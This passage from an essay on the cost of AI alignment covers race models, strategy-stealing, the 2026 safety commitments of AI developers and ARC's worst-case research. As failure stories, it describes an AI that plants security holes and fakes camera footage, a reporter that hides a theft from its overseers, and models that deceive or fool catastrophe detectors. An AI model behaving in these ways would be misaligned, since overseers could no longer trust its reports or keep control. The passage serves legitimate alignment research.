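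A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The price is the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when these are equal:

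*s* = µ/(*en*)

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives a number above 1.

If two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, a team that cuts its level by 0.01 gains 0.008 from being more likely to win and loses 0.005 from the higher risk of disaster, so each team cuts. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and loss are both 0.005 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team then has a 25 per cent chance of building a successful AI. Both consider this worse than keeping to full safety, which would have given each a 50 per cent chance.

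The table gives the chance of disaster for this case and some variations, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capabilities (µ = 1, *e* = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| No knowledge, enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| No knowledge, range of capabilities doubled (µ = 2) | 0% | 60% |

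In this model, more information about the teams' capabilities makes the outcome worse, which surprised the researchers. If all capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, but it can take only as much care over safety as its lead over the second team allows. With two teams and µ = 1, the average lead is a third, so the average safety level is also a third.

In this model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowers the score by *k* units instead, the same calculation gives *s* = µ/(*ken*). With two teams, halving *k* to 0.5 is enough to bring both up to full safety. With five teams, it reduces the risk only from 80 to 60 per cent, and full safety requires a *k* of 0.2 or less. Lowering *k* therefore helps a great deal, and it doesn't have to reach zero. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He calls safety "fully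 competitive" if it keeps up with even extremely incautious developers, and "adequately competitive" if its tax is low enough, given who is actually competing, that nobody loses control of AI. He thinks the second is enough.

The numbers in the table are not forecasts. The model assumes that the outcome depends entirely on a single winner, whereas Christiano thought it much more likely that the first developers of very capable AI would be among many with systems almost as good. Setting *e* to 1 is also extreme if "disaster" means something like human extinction, since most companies would presumably prefer to lose to a competitor. The model's teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers may underestimate it, and then even friendly rivals could cut back too far on safety.

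### Why matching unaligned AI might be enough

The requirement is that aligned systems keep up with unaligned ones, not that they beat them. Christiano justifies this with what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, named after an argument about games. In some symmetrical board games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then "steal" that strategy.

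Christiano applies the idea loosely to the long-term future. If people with aligned AI control 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1 per cent, the people's AI could copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence, on a larger scale. People should then expect to end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. He means "flexible" influence, which people can use for whatever they later decide they want. The copying depends on alignment, because without it the unaligned side would benefit from better thinking that people couldn't obtain for themselves.

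By the same argument, a persistent alignment tax is worse than a single loss. If the aligned side lost a tenth of its resources once, its share would fall from 99 to 98.9 per cent. But if the unaligned side doubled its resources every year, while safeguards slowed the aligned side's doubling to every 1.1 years, the 99-to-1 advantage would disappear after about 73 years. If the aligned side took two years to double, the advantage would disappear after about 13.

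Christiano himself listed most of the objections to the assumption, discussing ten ways it could fail even if researchers solve alignment. For instance, an unaligned AI could threaten to kill people or start a pandemic, and people can't make an equivalent threat against software. People also quarrel, obey laws that an unaligned AI would ignore, and often don't know what they want. Some may hand their resources to an unaligned system because they think at the time that it's a good idea.

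Wei Dai raised a deeper objection to Christiano's goal of building AI that accepts correction and respects what its user wants in the short term. Users make mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes should do worse than one that plans ruthlessly for the long term. Some good strategies may also be too complicated for the user to understand, let alone copy. Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he means something like "make me money, and make sure I remain in control of it", which a user can want without understanding how the AI does it. Dai suspected him of using a narrow idea of preferences when arguing for safety and a much broader one when arguing for competitiveness. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were only steps in training, and that the deployed system would draw on the judgement of a smarter overseer. This answer is consistent but depends on the training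 scheme working.

The mathematical support is also limited. Christiano drew on Taylor's results about coalitions in games where the players' shares add up to one. One of her theorems covers a very specific type of game, and another assumes a coalition of a certain size that knows the other players' strategies in advance. Some critics accept nearly all of Christiano's exceptions and conclude that the assumption is false. If they are right, an aligned system that only matches its rivals may still lose, and people would need either a large head start in resources or a way to stop others from deploying unaligned AI.

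### What developers might pay

The strategic argument depends on the assumption that developers will not voluntarily give up much for alignment. Christiano's own forecasts were less bleak. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, he predicted that 5 to 50 per cent of total investment would go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If they looked significant but subtle, he expected concern to delay AI by three to six months. In the median case among those that go badly, he expected a delay of one to two years.

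Alfour expected 1 to 5 per cent. He was more worried that the money would achieve little, because funders can't easily distinguish good alignment work from bad work or from public relations spending after a small accident. Christiano also expected companies to change their behaviour after clear warnings, such as an exercise showing that an AI coup had a real chance of success. Alfour doubted that laboratory demonstrations would persuade anyone, and thought a capable AI would not attempt a real takeover until it expected to succeed.

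These are shares of total investment. If alignment takes a share *a* of the total, the extra cost δ relative to everything else is *a*/(1 − *a*). This gives a range of about 5 to 100 per cent for Christiano and 1 to about 5 per cent for Alfour. On either forecast, developers would probably accept an extra cost of 1 per cent. They would accept 50 per cent only in roughly the more worried half of Christiano's scenarios, and a tenfold cost is outside both ranges. This is only a rough guide, because neither man was forecasting the cost of any particular method.

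### Evidence from 2026

The clearest support for the strategic argument this year came from Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that earlier versions of the company's safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is very nearly the argument Christiano made in 2017. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral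 commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains an appendix on when the company would still delay. Anthropic would delay if it had a highly capable model, or was about to have one, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon follow, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay if every relevant competitor had strong safety measures and its own were weaker. The first condition resembles Hubinger's test of training competitiveness, in which a team can use up its lead but no more. Neither condition covers a close race with a careless rival, the situation that worried Christiano.

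The change doesn't show that companies refuse to accept any extra cost, since Anthropic continued to accept a moderate cost and stopped promising only to accept an unlimited one. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its existing higher level of safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. These safeguards mainly protect against misuse and theft, for example by filtering out help with biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. Anthropic was concerned that the next levels might be impossible without collective action. Its example was a security standard for resisting the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers currently unattainable.

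In September, however, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is evidence that a leading developer will give up a finished model in the middle of a race. But the delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Customers also don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have accepted some of the loss for commercial reasons.

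Safety can also benefit a developer commercially. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, wins recruits because of it, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this works as Amodei says, a safeguard costs the developer less overall than it spends on it, and the developer may even gain. He admits that commercial pressure towards the bottom is also very real, and his more recent proposals suggest that he no longer expects the race to the top to be enough.

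In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. The plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments and testing and set "speed limits" to prevent fully self-improving AI. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

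At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) explains that the limits would change over time and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Amodei instead wants governments to help set the pace by law. Under either plan, developers would slow down together instead of one at a time.

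There is some reason to suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but also that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and a leader may gain from rules that preserve the companies' current positions. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that by December Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside his company.

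The agreement that companies have signed is much weaker. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord includes internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A signatory that expects a rival to ignore the commitments still has the incentive, described by Armstrong and colleagues, to cut corners.

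### How far coordination would loosen the requirement

An overhead puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage only if its competitors can avoid it. If a law required every developer to use a method with a 50 per cent overhead, they would all build more slowly or charge more, but none would fall behind by complying. The acceptable δ would then depend on how much society is willing to give up for safety, which could be far more than one company can give up alone.

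In the race model, such a rule would need enforcement because a team can gain by secretly breaking it. If both teams in the earlier example agree to full safety, a team that secretly cuts its safety level by 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.005. The temptation is greater than at a safety level of 0.8, because a more careful rival is more likely to succeed if it wins. A method with a lower extra cost reduces the temptation, and at *k* = 0.5 a team gains no more than it loses by cheating. Low extra cost and coordination are therefore only partly substitutes, since a lower cost also makes an agreement easier to keep.

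Enforcement also requires a way to check what developers are doing. According to Scientific American, Anthropic attached two conditions to its suggested global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. The leading labs would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Finding a good measure is already proving difficult. OpenAI has suggested basing its limits on how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

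Under a national law, Christiano's argument would still apply to international competition. American companies would no longer have to worry about careless American rivals, but the acceptable overhead would still depend on how far behind their foreign rivals were. If the nearest developer outside the agreement were six months behind, those inside it could all delay by about six months before losing the lead. An agreement that included China would allow a much longer delay. A complete halt, which MIRI has called for, would need to cover every country able to build such systems.

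Cost would matter even under a universal agreement. Christiano guessed that without competition the problem might still be about a third as large, because people want to be richer and have better technology soon, whether or not they have competitors. A method that made AI ten times as expensive would postpone many of those benefits, and voters might not support it for long. But a method with an overhead of 20 or 50 per cent could be well worth using under a law that all the leading developers had to follow, even though it would fail the requirement as Christiano states it.

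## How the requirement rules out proposals in worst-case research

In Christiano's research, one plausible failure story is enough to reject a training procedure, whether the story ends in egregious misalignment or with a system that is safe but uncompetitive. A 50 per cent overhead would probably count as a failure, even though a law could make a method with that overhead worth using.

Without the competitiveness requirement, building nothing would count as a solution, because it is perfectly safe. ARC has mentioned a less trivial solution if performance doesn't matter, which is to train a model to predict what people would predict instead of what will actually happen. Such a model would contain little information that people don't already have, so little could stay hidden from them. For the same reason, it would be little help with problems they can't solve.

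### The builder-breaker game

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe this way of working as a game between a builder, who proposes training procedures, and a breaker, who tries to show that they can fail. One researcher can play both sides. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training procedure.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a possible world in which the procedure might fail. It only needs the details that matter, such as how the trained network works inside.
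3. The builder describes the good behaviour that training should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad behaviour that training could produce instead.
5. The builder argues that the breaker's story is implausible. This may mean asking for more and more detail until the story contradicts itself.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder has to find a new procedure. ARC hopes to find a procedure that nobody can break on paper, which researchers can then test in practice. A test case that defeats every procedure anyone can think of would also be a useful result.

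The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. A test case can be strange, as long as it is consistent with itself and with what people know about the world. Computer scientists often judge algorithms in a similar way, by looking for an input that makes them run slowly.

ARC is this strict mainly because it fears that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. The game is also quick, since researchers can try many procedures on paper in the time it would take to build one.

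### From human feedback to imitative generalization

Christiano has illustrated the method with three of his own proposals, each of which was an attempt to repair the one before.

The first is the benchmark from 2018, in which people rate predicted videos and the AI searches for plans that lead to highly rated futures. In the failure story, the AI's predictions account for things the raters can't see. A plan might change a few configuration files, opening a security hole that no person would recognise, and send a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The AI could later use this access to make the cameras show false footage. False footage can look better than any real future, so the search selects plans that produce it.

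Christiano thinks that something like this is pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and that it might take a long time. In the game, a plausible story of failure is enough to rule out a proposal. This proposal fails only on safety, because it is the benchmark for competitiveness and so adds no overhead.

An obvious repair is to give the raters help. In iterated amplification, which includes the imitative version that Hubinger assessed, trusted AI assistants work together or think for longer, and their joint work is used to train a more capable assistant. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account, compares each cycle to two steps forward and one step back, because the group is much more capable than one assistant and the newly trained assistant keeps only some of that gain. The group therefore remains stronger than the assistant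 it is training and can check that assistant's reasoning. Thorough checks take a lot of work, so the group makes them at random, as a tax authority does, and penalises any deception severely.

With this help, raters might learn about the security hole. But the assistants can only point out what they can work out themselves. Suppose that gradient descent has compared a vast number of possible models of the physical world and settled on one that predicts very accurately what the cameras show, and also predicts events that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. The search that produced this model was far larger than any calculation the finished AI can do when it answers a question, and nobody knows how to divide that search into pieces that assistants could do.

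Developers can then either refuse to use a model they can't check, and lose to competitors who do use it, or use it and face the same hidden attack as before. Amplification therefore fails on either competitiveness or safety, depending on which they choose. If only safety mattered, they could throw the model away.

Imitative generalization tries to give people the missing knowledge. As *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains, overseers need everything a model knows in order to judge its suggestions, but they can train it to answer only the questions that people can already answer. Christiano's idea is to change what the computer searches for. It looks for a description of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants, and that lets them predict the data themselves. In simplified form, it looks for the description *z* with the highest score:

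score(*z*) = log *P*(*z*) + log *P*(*D*|*z*)

Here *P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the description *z*, and *P*(*D*|*z*) is the probability they would give to the data *D* if they accepted *z*. A network learns to imitate these judgements because people couldn't read every candidate description.

In this failure story, a description is written entirely in terms of atoms. Suppose its plausibility term is −1,000 and its data term is −5,000, for a score of −6,000. Adding a dictionary that explains which arrangements of atoms are people, computers or diamonds makes the description less plausible, so the plausibility term falls to −1,200. The data term stays the same because the computer could already compute the video from the atoms, so the score falls to −6,200 and the search drops the dictionary. People can predict the video perfectly but can't tell whether anyone has hacked the camera,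 so the proposal fails on safety.

Christiano found that his first version of this story contradicted itself, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. By the rules of the game, the builder had won that round. But the problem came back when he imagined an AI that used its own shortcuts, expressed in concepts unfamiliar to people, instead of simulating every atom.

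### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues study the same difficulty in a simpler setting. An AI guards a diamond in a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. Like the 2018 benchmark, it chooses its actions using a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show. Some plans stop a thief, but the video looks just as good under plans that let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera.

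To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow take the fake or the screen into account. Information that a network uses but doesn't output is called its latent knowledge. The builder wants to add a "reporter", a second part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

Adding more cameras might help, but a sufficiently capable AI might fool them too. The researchers also don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

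The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple cases, where people can see what happened and label the answers correctly. The breaker replies with a test case in which both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of linked variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a variable for where the diamond is.

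In this world, training could produce either of two reporters. The honest one, which ARC calls the direct translator, reads the diamond's state from the predictor's variables and translates it into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person watching would believe. Both give the same correct answers when people understand what happened, so the training data can't distinguish them. After a well-hidden theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people labelling the data make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, which makes the same mistake.

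To win, the breaker must describe a case where the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing the right one. A borderline case isn't enough. A clear example is an AI that correctly predicts what the camera will show because of a theft, then denies that there was a theft. The researchers have no formal definition of knowledge, but they think cases like this don't need one.

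The researchers also require that training take a similar amount of computation to the benchmark's and that the finished model run in a similar time. When nobody is asking it questions, the model must do its original job about as well. These conditions are close to the limits δ and ε in the formula for the requirement, with an added limit on running time, but the researchers don't give any numbers.

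In practice, the conditions restrict changes to the predictor much more than changes to the reporter. ARC explained to a reader that training the reporter might cost about 10 per cent as much as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's cost would then raise the overhead from 10 to 20 per cent, which is tolerable. Changing how the predictor learns could reduce competitiveness far more.

### When learning costs more than prediction

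The builder next proposes asking a person to operate the vault and try to fool observers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. If the operator labels the answer, a reporter that imitates the observer will be wrong.

A better imitator could check all 100 weaknesses. It would match the operator on every training example but still miss an attack that no person could have thought of. For example, a more capable AI might corrupt the computer's memory by exploiting some fact about transistors that people haven't discovered.

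The builder therefore proposes to use AI assistants to teach people everything the predictor knows. The researchers call this "doing science", which covers all the ways people improve their understanding, from reading books to running experiments. They generously assume, in the builder's favour, that methods such as amplification and debate (in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge) can produce honest assistants that do their best. Well-taught operators could then carry out the transistor attack themselves and label the result correctly.

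The breaker replies that there is no particular reason why science should reach the predictor's knowledge with the same amount of computation as gradient descent. Gradient descent doesn't require anyone to understand the result, while science improves people's understanding through steps they can follow. The researchers compare a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more computation to train.

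To illustrate the reply, suppose that training the predictor costs $100 million and the requirement allows 10 per cent extra, or $10 million. Teaching people everything the predictor knows would cost $500 million, so with $10 million the assistants can teach only a small part of it. Training could then produce a reporter that answers according to the best understanding people can reach for $10 million. It would pass every check that people can afford. When the AI finds a plan that exploits the rest of the predictor's knowledge, this reporter will answer that the diamond is safe.

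| Cost of training the predictor | Cost of teaching people what it knows | Extra spending allowed | Does the counterexample work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $8 million | $10 million | No |
| $100 million | $500 million | $10 million | Yes |
| $100 million | $500 million | $500 million | No |

The last two rows describe the same technology and equally honest assistants. Only the spending limit is different. With $500 million to spend, people would learn everything the predictor knows, and there would be no unfamiliar knowledge left for it to exploit. This counterexample therefore depends entirely on the cost limit, even though the story ends with a stolen diamond. (Ideally, the researchers would like the extra cost to be sublinear, which makes the limit stricter still for large systems.)

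The first row matters too, because nobody knows whether science takes more resources than gradient descent. The researchers say only that it plausibly could. They would accept an argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can with similar resources, but they didn't have one. In a real project, a team might try the proposal and find that it didn't take too many resources. In the game, the researchers reject it because it could take too many in some possible world.

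When a reader asked whether the proposal would work with unlimited money, ARC guessed that it probably wouldn't, at least not without a lot more effort, though the counterexamples would be less obvious and "weirder". The reader had hoped for a solution that was merely very expensive, because it is often easier to find an inefficient solution and then improve it. ARC didn't know of any such solution to the general problem.

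An objection that a proposal is uncompetitive can end a round before anyone has carefully examined whether the uncompetitive version is safe. I think this is a real drawback of the method.

 That would be useful to know if governments ever allowed larger overheads.

The cost objection leads to the builder's next proposal, which is imitative generalization again. If gradient descent is so much cheaper than science, people could use gradient descent to improve their own understanding. In the example, the $100 million that would have trained an unreadable predictor instead pays for a search for the best changes to the human Bayes net, and nobody has to spend another $500 million on science.

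The breaker answers that the best Bayes net for predicting video may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber". People could adopt it, make excellent predictions and still be unable to label the answers. The researchers call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of basic concepts someone uses to describe the world. The proposal therefore meets the competitiveness requirement but is not safe.

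People can now at least examine the net. The researchers imagine aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the program, we might find ourselves in it within a few years. If people could reliably recognise the right translation, they might be able to train a reporter to use it.

The remaining proposals add a penalty meant to make training favour the direct translator. One option is to penalise computation, since the translator can reuse the predictor's work while the human simulator has to reason through a whole human view of the world. But if the predictor is large enough, even looking up the answer could take more computation than imitating a person. The researchers found this idea more promising than most, but none of the penalties they tried worked in every case.

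A reader suggested the simpler approach of rewarding the predictor during training for using concepts that people can recognise. ARC rejected this because the most effective way to predict the world might be incomprehensible, and a competitor who allowed it would have a better predictor. ARC accepted that the suggestion might work in practice if the loss of performance was small and developers agreed not to build riskier predictors, but the builder in the game isn't allowed to assume such an agreement.

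### Can weak parts match the benchmark?

The SmartVault argument assumes for the sake of discussion that amplification works. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI doubted that it could work, asking in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) how a large number of weak, trustworthy agents could ever do what a powerful AI can.

His example is an agent that runs for one day, starting with only arithmetic and bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asks how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the loss changes. He chose this method because no everyday metaphor would let someone without calculus use it in a design. He also thought Christiano planned to start with agents less capable than an average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90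 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

The agents could follow instructions that together run a much smarter program, as clerks could carry out the steps of a computer program by hand. But then the system may not be aligned, because none of the agents would understand what the program was doing and their good intentions would have no effect on it. Restricting them to what they understand could avoid this problem, but the system may then be too weak to compete.

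Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but argued that misalignment comes from specific pressures in a system. He wanted to start with weak agents that are free of harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat the process. He thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky about capability was over how far people can break intellectual work into pieces, and proposed to settle it by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, so he wanted to find simpler tasks on which the two expected different results.

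Zhu gives an argument for Christiano's optimism. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. A person with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years.

Even if all of these guesses are right, it follows only that there is no absolute limit on what the weaker reasoner can do. A method that needs two billion years of thought is not competitive. Amplification is supposed to avoid most of this thinking by training a new assistant after each round, so that the next round can start from the group's answers without repeating all the work. Yudkowsky's challenge is therefore partly about whether that training saves enough work, which can't be settled by an argument about unlimited thinking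 time.

How finely people divide the work also matters. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay found it plausible that large teams of scientists who each think for a week could reproduce any human intellectual progress, because a newcomer could spend a day or two learning what the others had found and still have time to add something. The commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, because they would have too little time to understand the problem and would be carrying out a process that none of them understood. Zhu lists the safe division of tasks among the main open problems in Christiano's programme, and mentions that a group called Ought was collecting evidence on it.

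The two men also discussed how much slower an aligned system could be and still be competitive. Yudkowsky recalled an earlier scheme that trained a million predictors and compared them to expose dishonest ones, which he thought would make the system a million times slower. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, but said that the scheme had been only one possible approach and that he had since become pessimistic about it. Yudkowsky asked for something closer to 20 to 1, while Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". With a $100 million benchmark, Yudkowsky would accept a cost of about $2 billion, and Christiano would have almost given up at $1 billion.

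### Is the rule too strict?

The "universal quantifier" that Taylor noticed, the demand to match every unaligned system, applies fully here because the breaker chooses the system. For the SmartVault, a proposal has to work however the predictor learns to reason. In practice, ARC is a bit more flexible. It told a reader that a solution should work for more or less any network design, but that one limited to transformers, the design behind today's language models, would still be interesting.

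Taylor didn't think the quantifier was a reason to stop working on Christiano's approach. She was somewhat optimistic about it and more pessimistic about the alternatives. If the approach was doomed, she expected researchers to run into a clear obstruction that would show them exactly how to relax the requirement. She also thought other researchers should work in parallel on approaches that don't try to convert every unaligned system.

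Her example of a clear obstruction comes from statistics. If new cases come from the same source as the training data, there are good guarantees about how well a model will do on them. Those guarantees disappear if the new cases are recognisably different, because two models can give the same answers on all the training data and then behave completely differently on the new cases. No method that uses only the training data can tell two such models apart. The direct translator and the human simulator are such a pair, which is why ARC had to look inside the network for a difference between them.

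Wei Dai doubted that the search would produce such a clear answer. He thought that efficient aligned AI systems almost certainly exist among all possible systems, so nobody is likely to find a fundamental reason why they are impossible. They will probably take more time and money than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons. An aligned system has to represent complicated human values or keep a person in control, which makes it harder to design, maintain and secure. Every new version also risks losing the alignment of the old one.

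Yudkowsky gave an example of why a careful project can take longer. A team that wants a program to solve a Rubik's Cube can run it and see whether it works. A careful team also needs to know that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send hidden phone signals, and there is no simple test for that. He thought difficulties like this could very plausibly add two years to a project.

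Dai also questioned the value of any impossibility result, because it would cover only a tiny part of possible AI designs and developers would assume that some other design could be both aligned and competitive. Christiano thought that a result about one line of research would be enough, because developers could then switch to a safer line, or carry on and accept that they needed other protections. Taylor expected a recognisable pattern even if alignment weakened algorithms in untidy ways. Within ten years, researchers might have built aligned versions of many algorithms and found that each lacked some source of power that the original had. If there were also good reasons to think that this pattern would continue indefinitely, she would treat it as close to a fundamental obstruction.

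Dai's point about the range of possible designs is weaker now that the leading systems are all large networks trained by gradient descent. A proof that nobody can cheaply align such systems would affect every major developer. His point about untidy costs is harder to answer. If aligned systems end up costing 40 per cent more because of dozens of small expenses, the breaker might never find a decisive story against a procedure that looks fine in theory, and only measurements of real systems would reveal the problem. Christiano partly accepts this, since he expects practical work to cost far more than the theory even if the theory succeeds.

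Another common complaint is that the failure stories are unrealistic, because real networks don't reason with a single Bayes net or simulate physics atom by atom. Christiano answers that real networks probably do some things that resemble these simple kinds of reasoning, and that a method which fails on the simple kinds is unlikely to work on a messier mixture. This is a reasonable way to find problems, but it gives much less reason to trust an objection that a proposal takes too many resources, because how many more resources science takes than gradient descent depends on details the simple stories leave out.

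The rules of the game are also vague because people have to judge what counts as "plausible". Christiano points to the early days of cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only later turned them into exact definitions. He admits that his problem is less precise than most in theoretical computer science, and that feasibility is one of his biggest concerns.

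He bases his estimate of a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story on a "soup of optimistic intuitions". In mathematics and theoretical computer science, he finds it surprising how often people either solve a problem or learn why they can't. Modern machine learning also relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and work at large scale, and he thinks an alignment method might do the same. In December 2021, he gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the narrower problem of latent knowledge had a worst-case solution, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress on it within a year. He also thought there was a good chance, maybe 50 per cent, that no big theoretical insights were coming and only practical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and practical research to go on at the same time.

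## ARC's formal cost limits for understanding a trained network

One of the SmartVault proposals failed because teaching people everything a predictor knows might take too many resources. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) more recent work avoids this problem by looking for explanations that people don't need to understand. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations written in a formal language. They may be as long as the neural network they describe and just as hard for a person to read. An algorithm uses the explanation to predict how the network will behave. ARC has set formal limits on how long the prediction may take and on how long finding the explanation may take.

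### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

ARC wants these explanations for a fairly simple alignment scheme. Developers build a "catastrophe detector", which labels each of a model's outputs 1 if catastrophic and 0 if not. The detector could be a group of AI systems that investigate an output at length. The developers then look for kinds of input that make catastrophic outputs more likely, and train the model to make such outputs less likely.

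Investigating every output after release might be far too slow, so the developers have to remove the dangerous behaviour during training. For that they need the average of the detector's labels, which is the probability of a catastrophe. Counting catastrophes on random inputs doesn't work well when they are rare. If a catastrophe happens on one input in a billion, a million test runs will almost certainly show none, so there is nothing for training to correct.

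Knowing how the model works can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In ARC's example, the detector outputs 1 only if three independent conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling alone would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. At a million runs a second, the first method takes more than 30,000 years and the second takes three seconds.

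A million runs per condition is the bare minimum, since there is a 37 per cent chance that a one-in-a-million event doesn't occur in any of them. With 100 million runs each, the estimates would be accurate to about 10 per cent and the calculation would still take only five minutes. The assumption of independence matters much more. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, so the explanation has to get the relationship between the conditions right.

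Another weakness of the scheme is that a model smarter than the detector might fool it. ARC hopes to deal with this separately through "mechanistic anomaly detection", a way of flagging outputs that look safe for an unusual reason.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. It uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *M* | the network's architecture, with the catastrophe detector attached |
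| θ | the network's weights |
| *x* | a random input |
| *c* | the "context", a second random input that stays fixed while *x* varies |
| μ(*c*), *v*(*c*) | the average and the variance of the output over all *x*, for a given *c* |
| π | the explanation |
| ε | the tolerance (a smaller ε allows more time and demands more accuracy) |
| *G* | the estimator, an algorithm that takes θ, π, *c* and ε and estimates μ(*c*) |

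(In the formula for the competitiveness requirement, ε was the acceptable loss of performance. Here it has nothing to do with performance.)

The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator *G*, and that every choice of weights has an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of the weights, such that for every ε:

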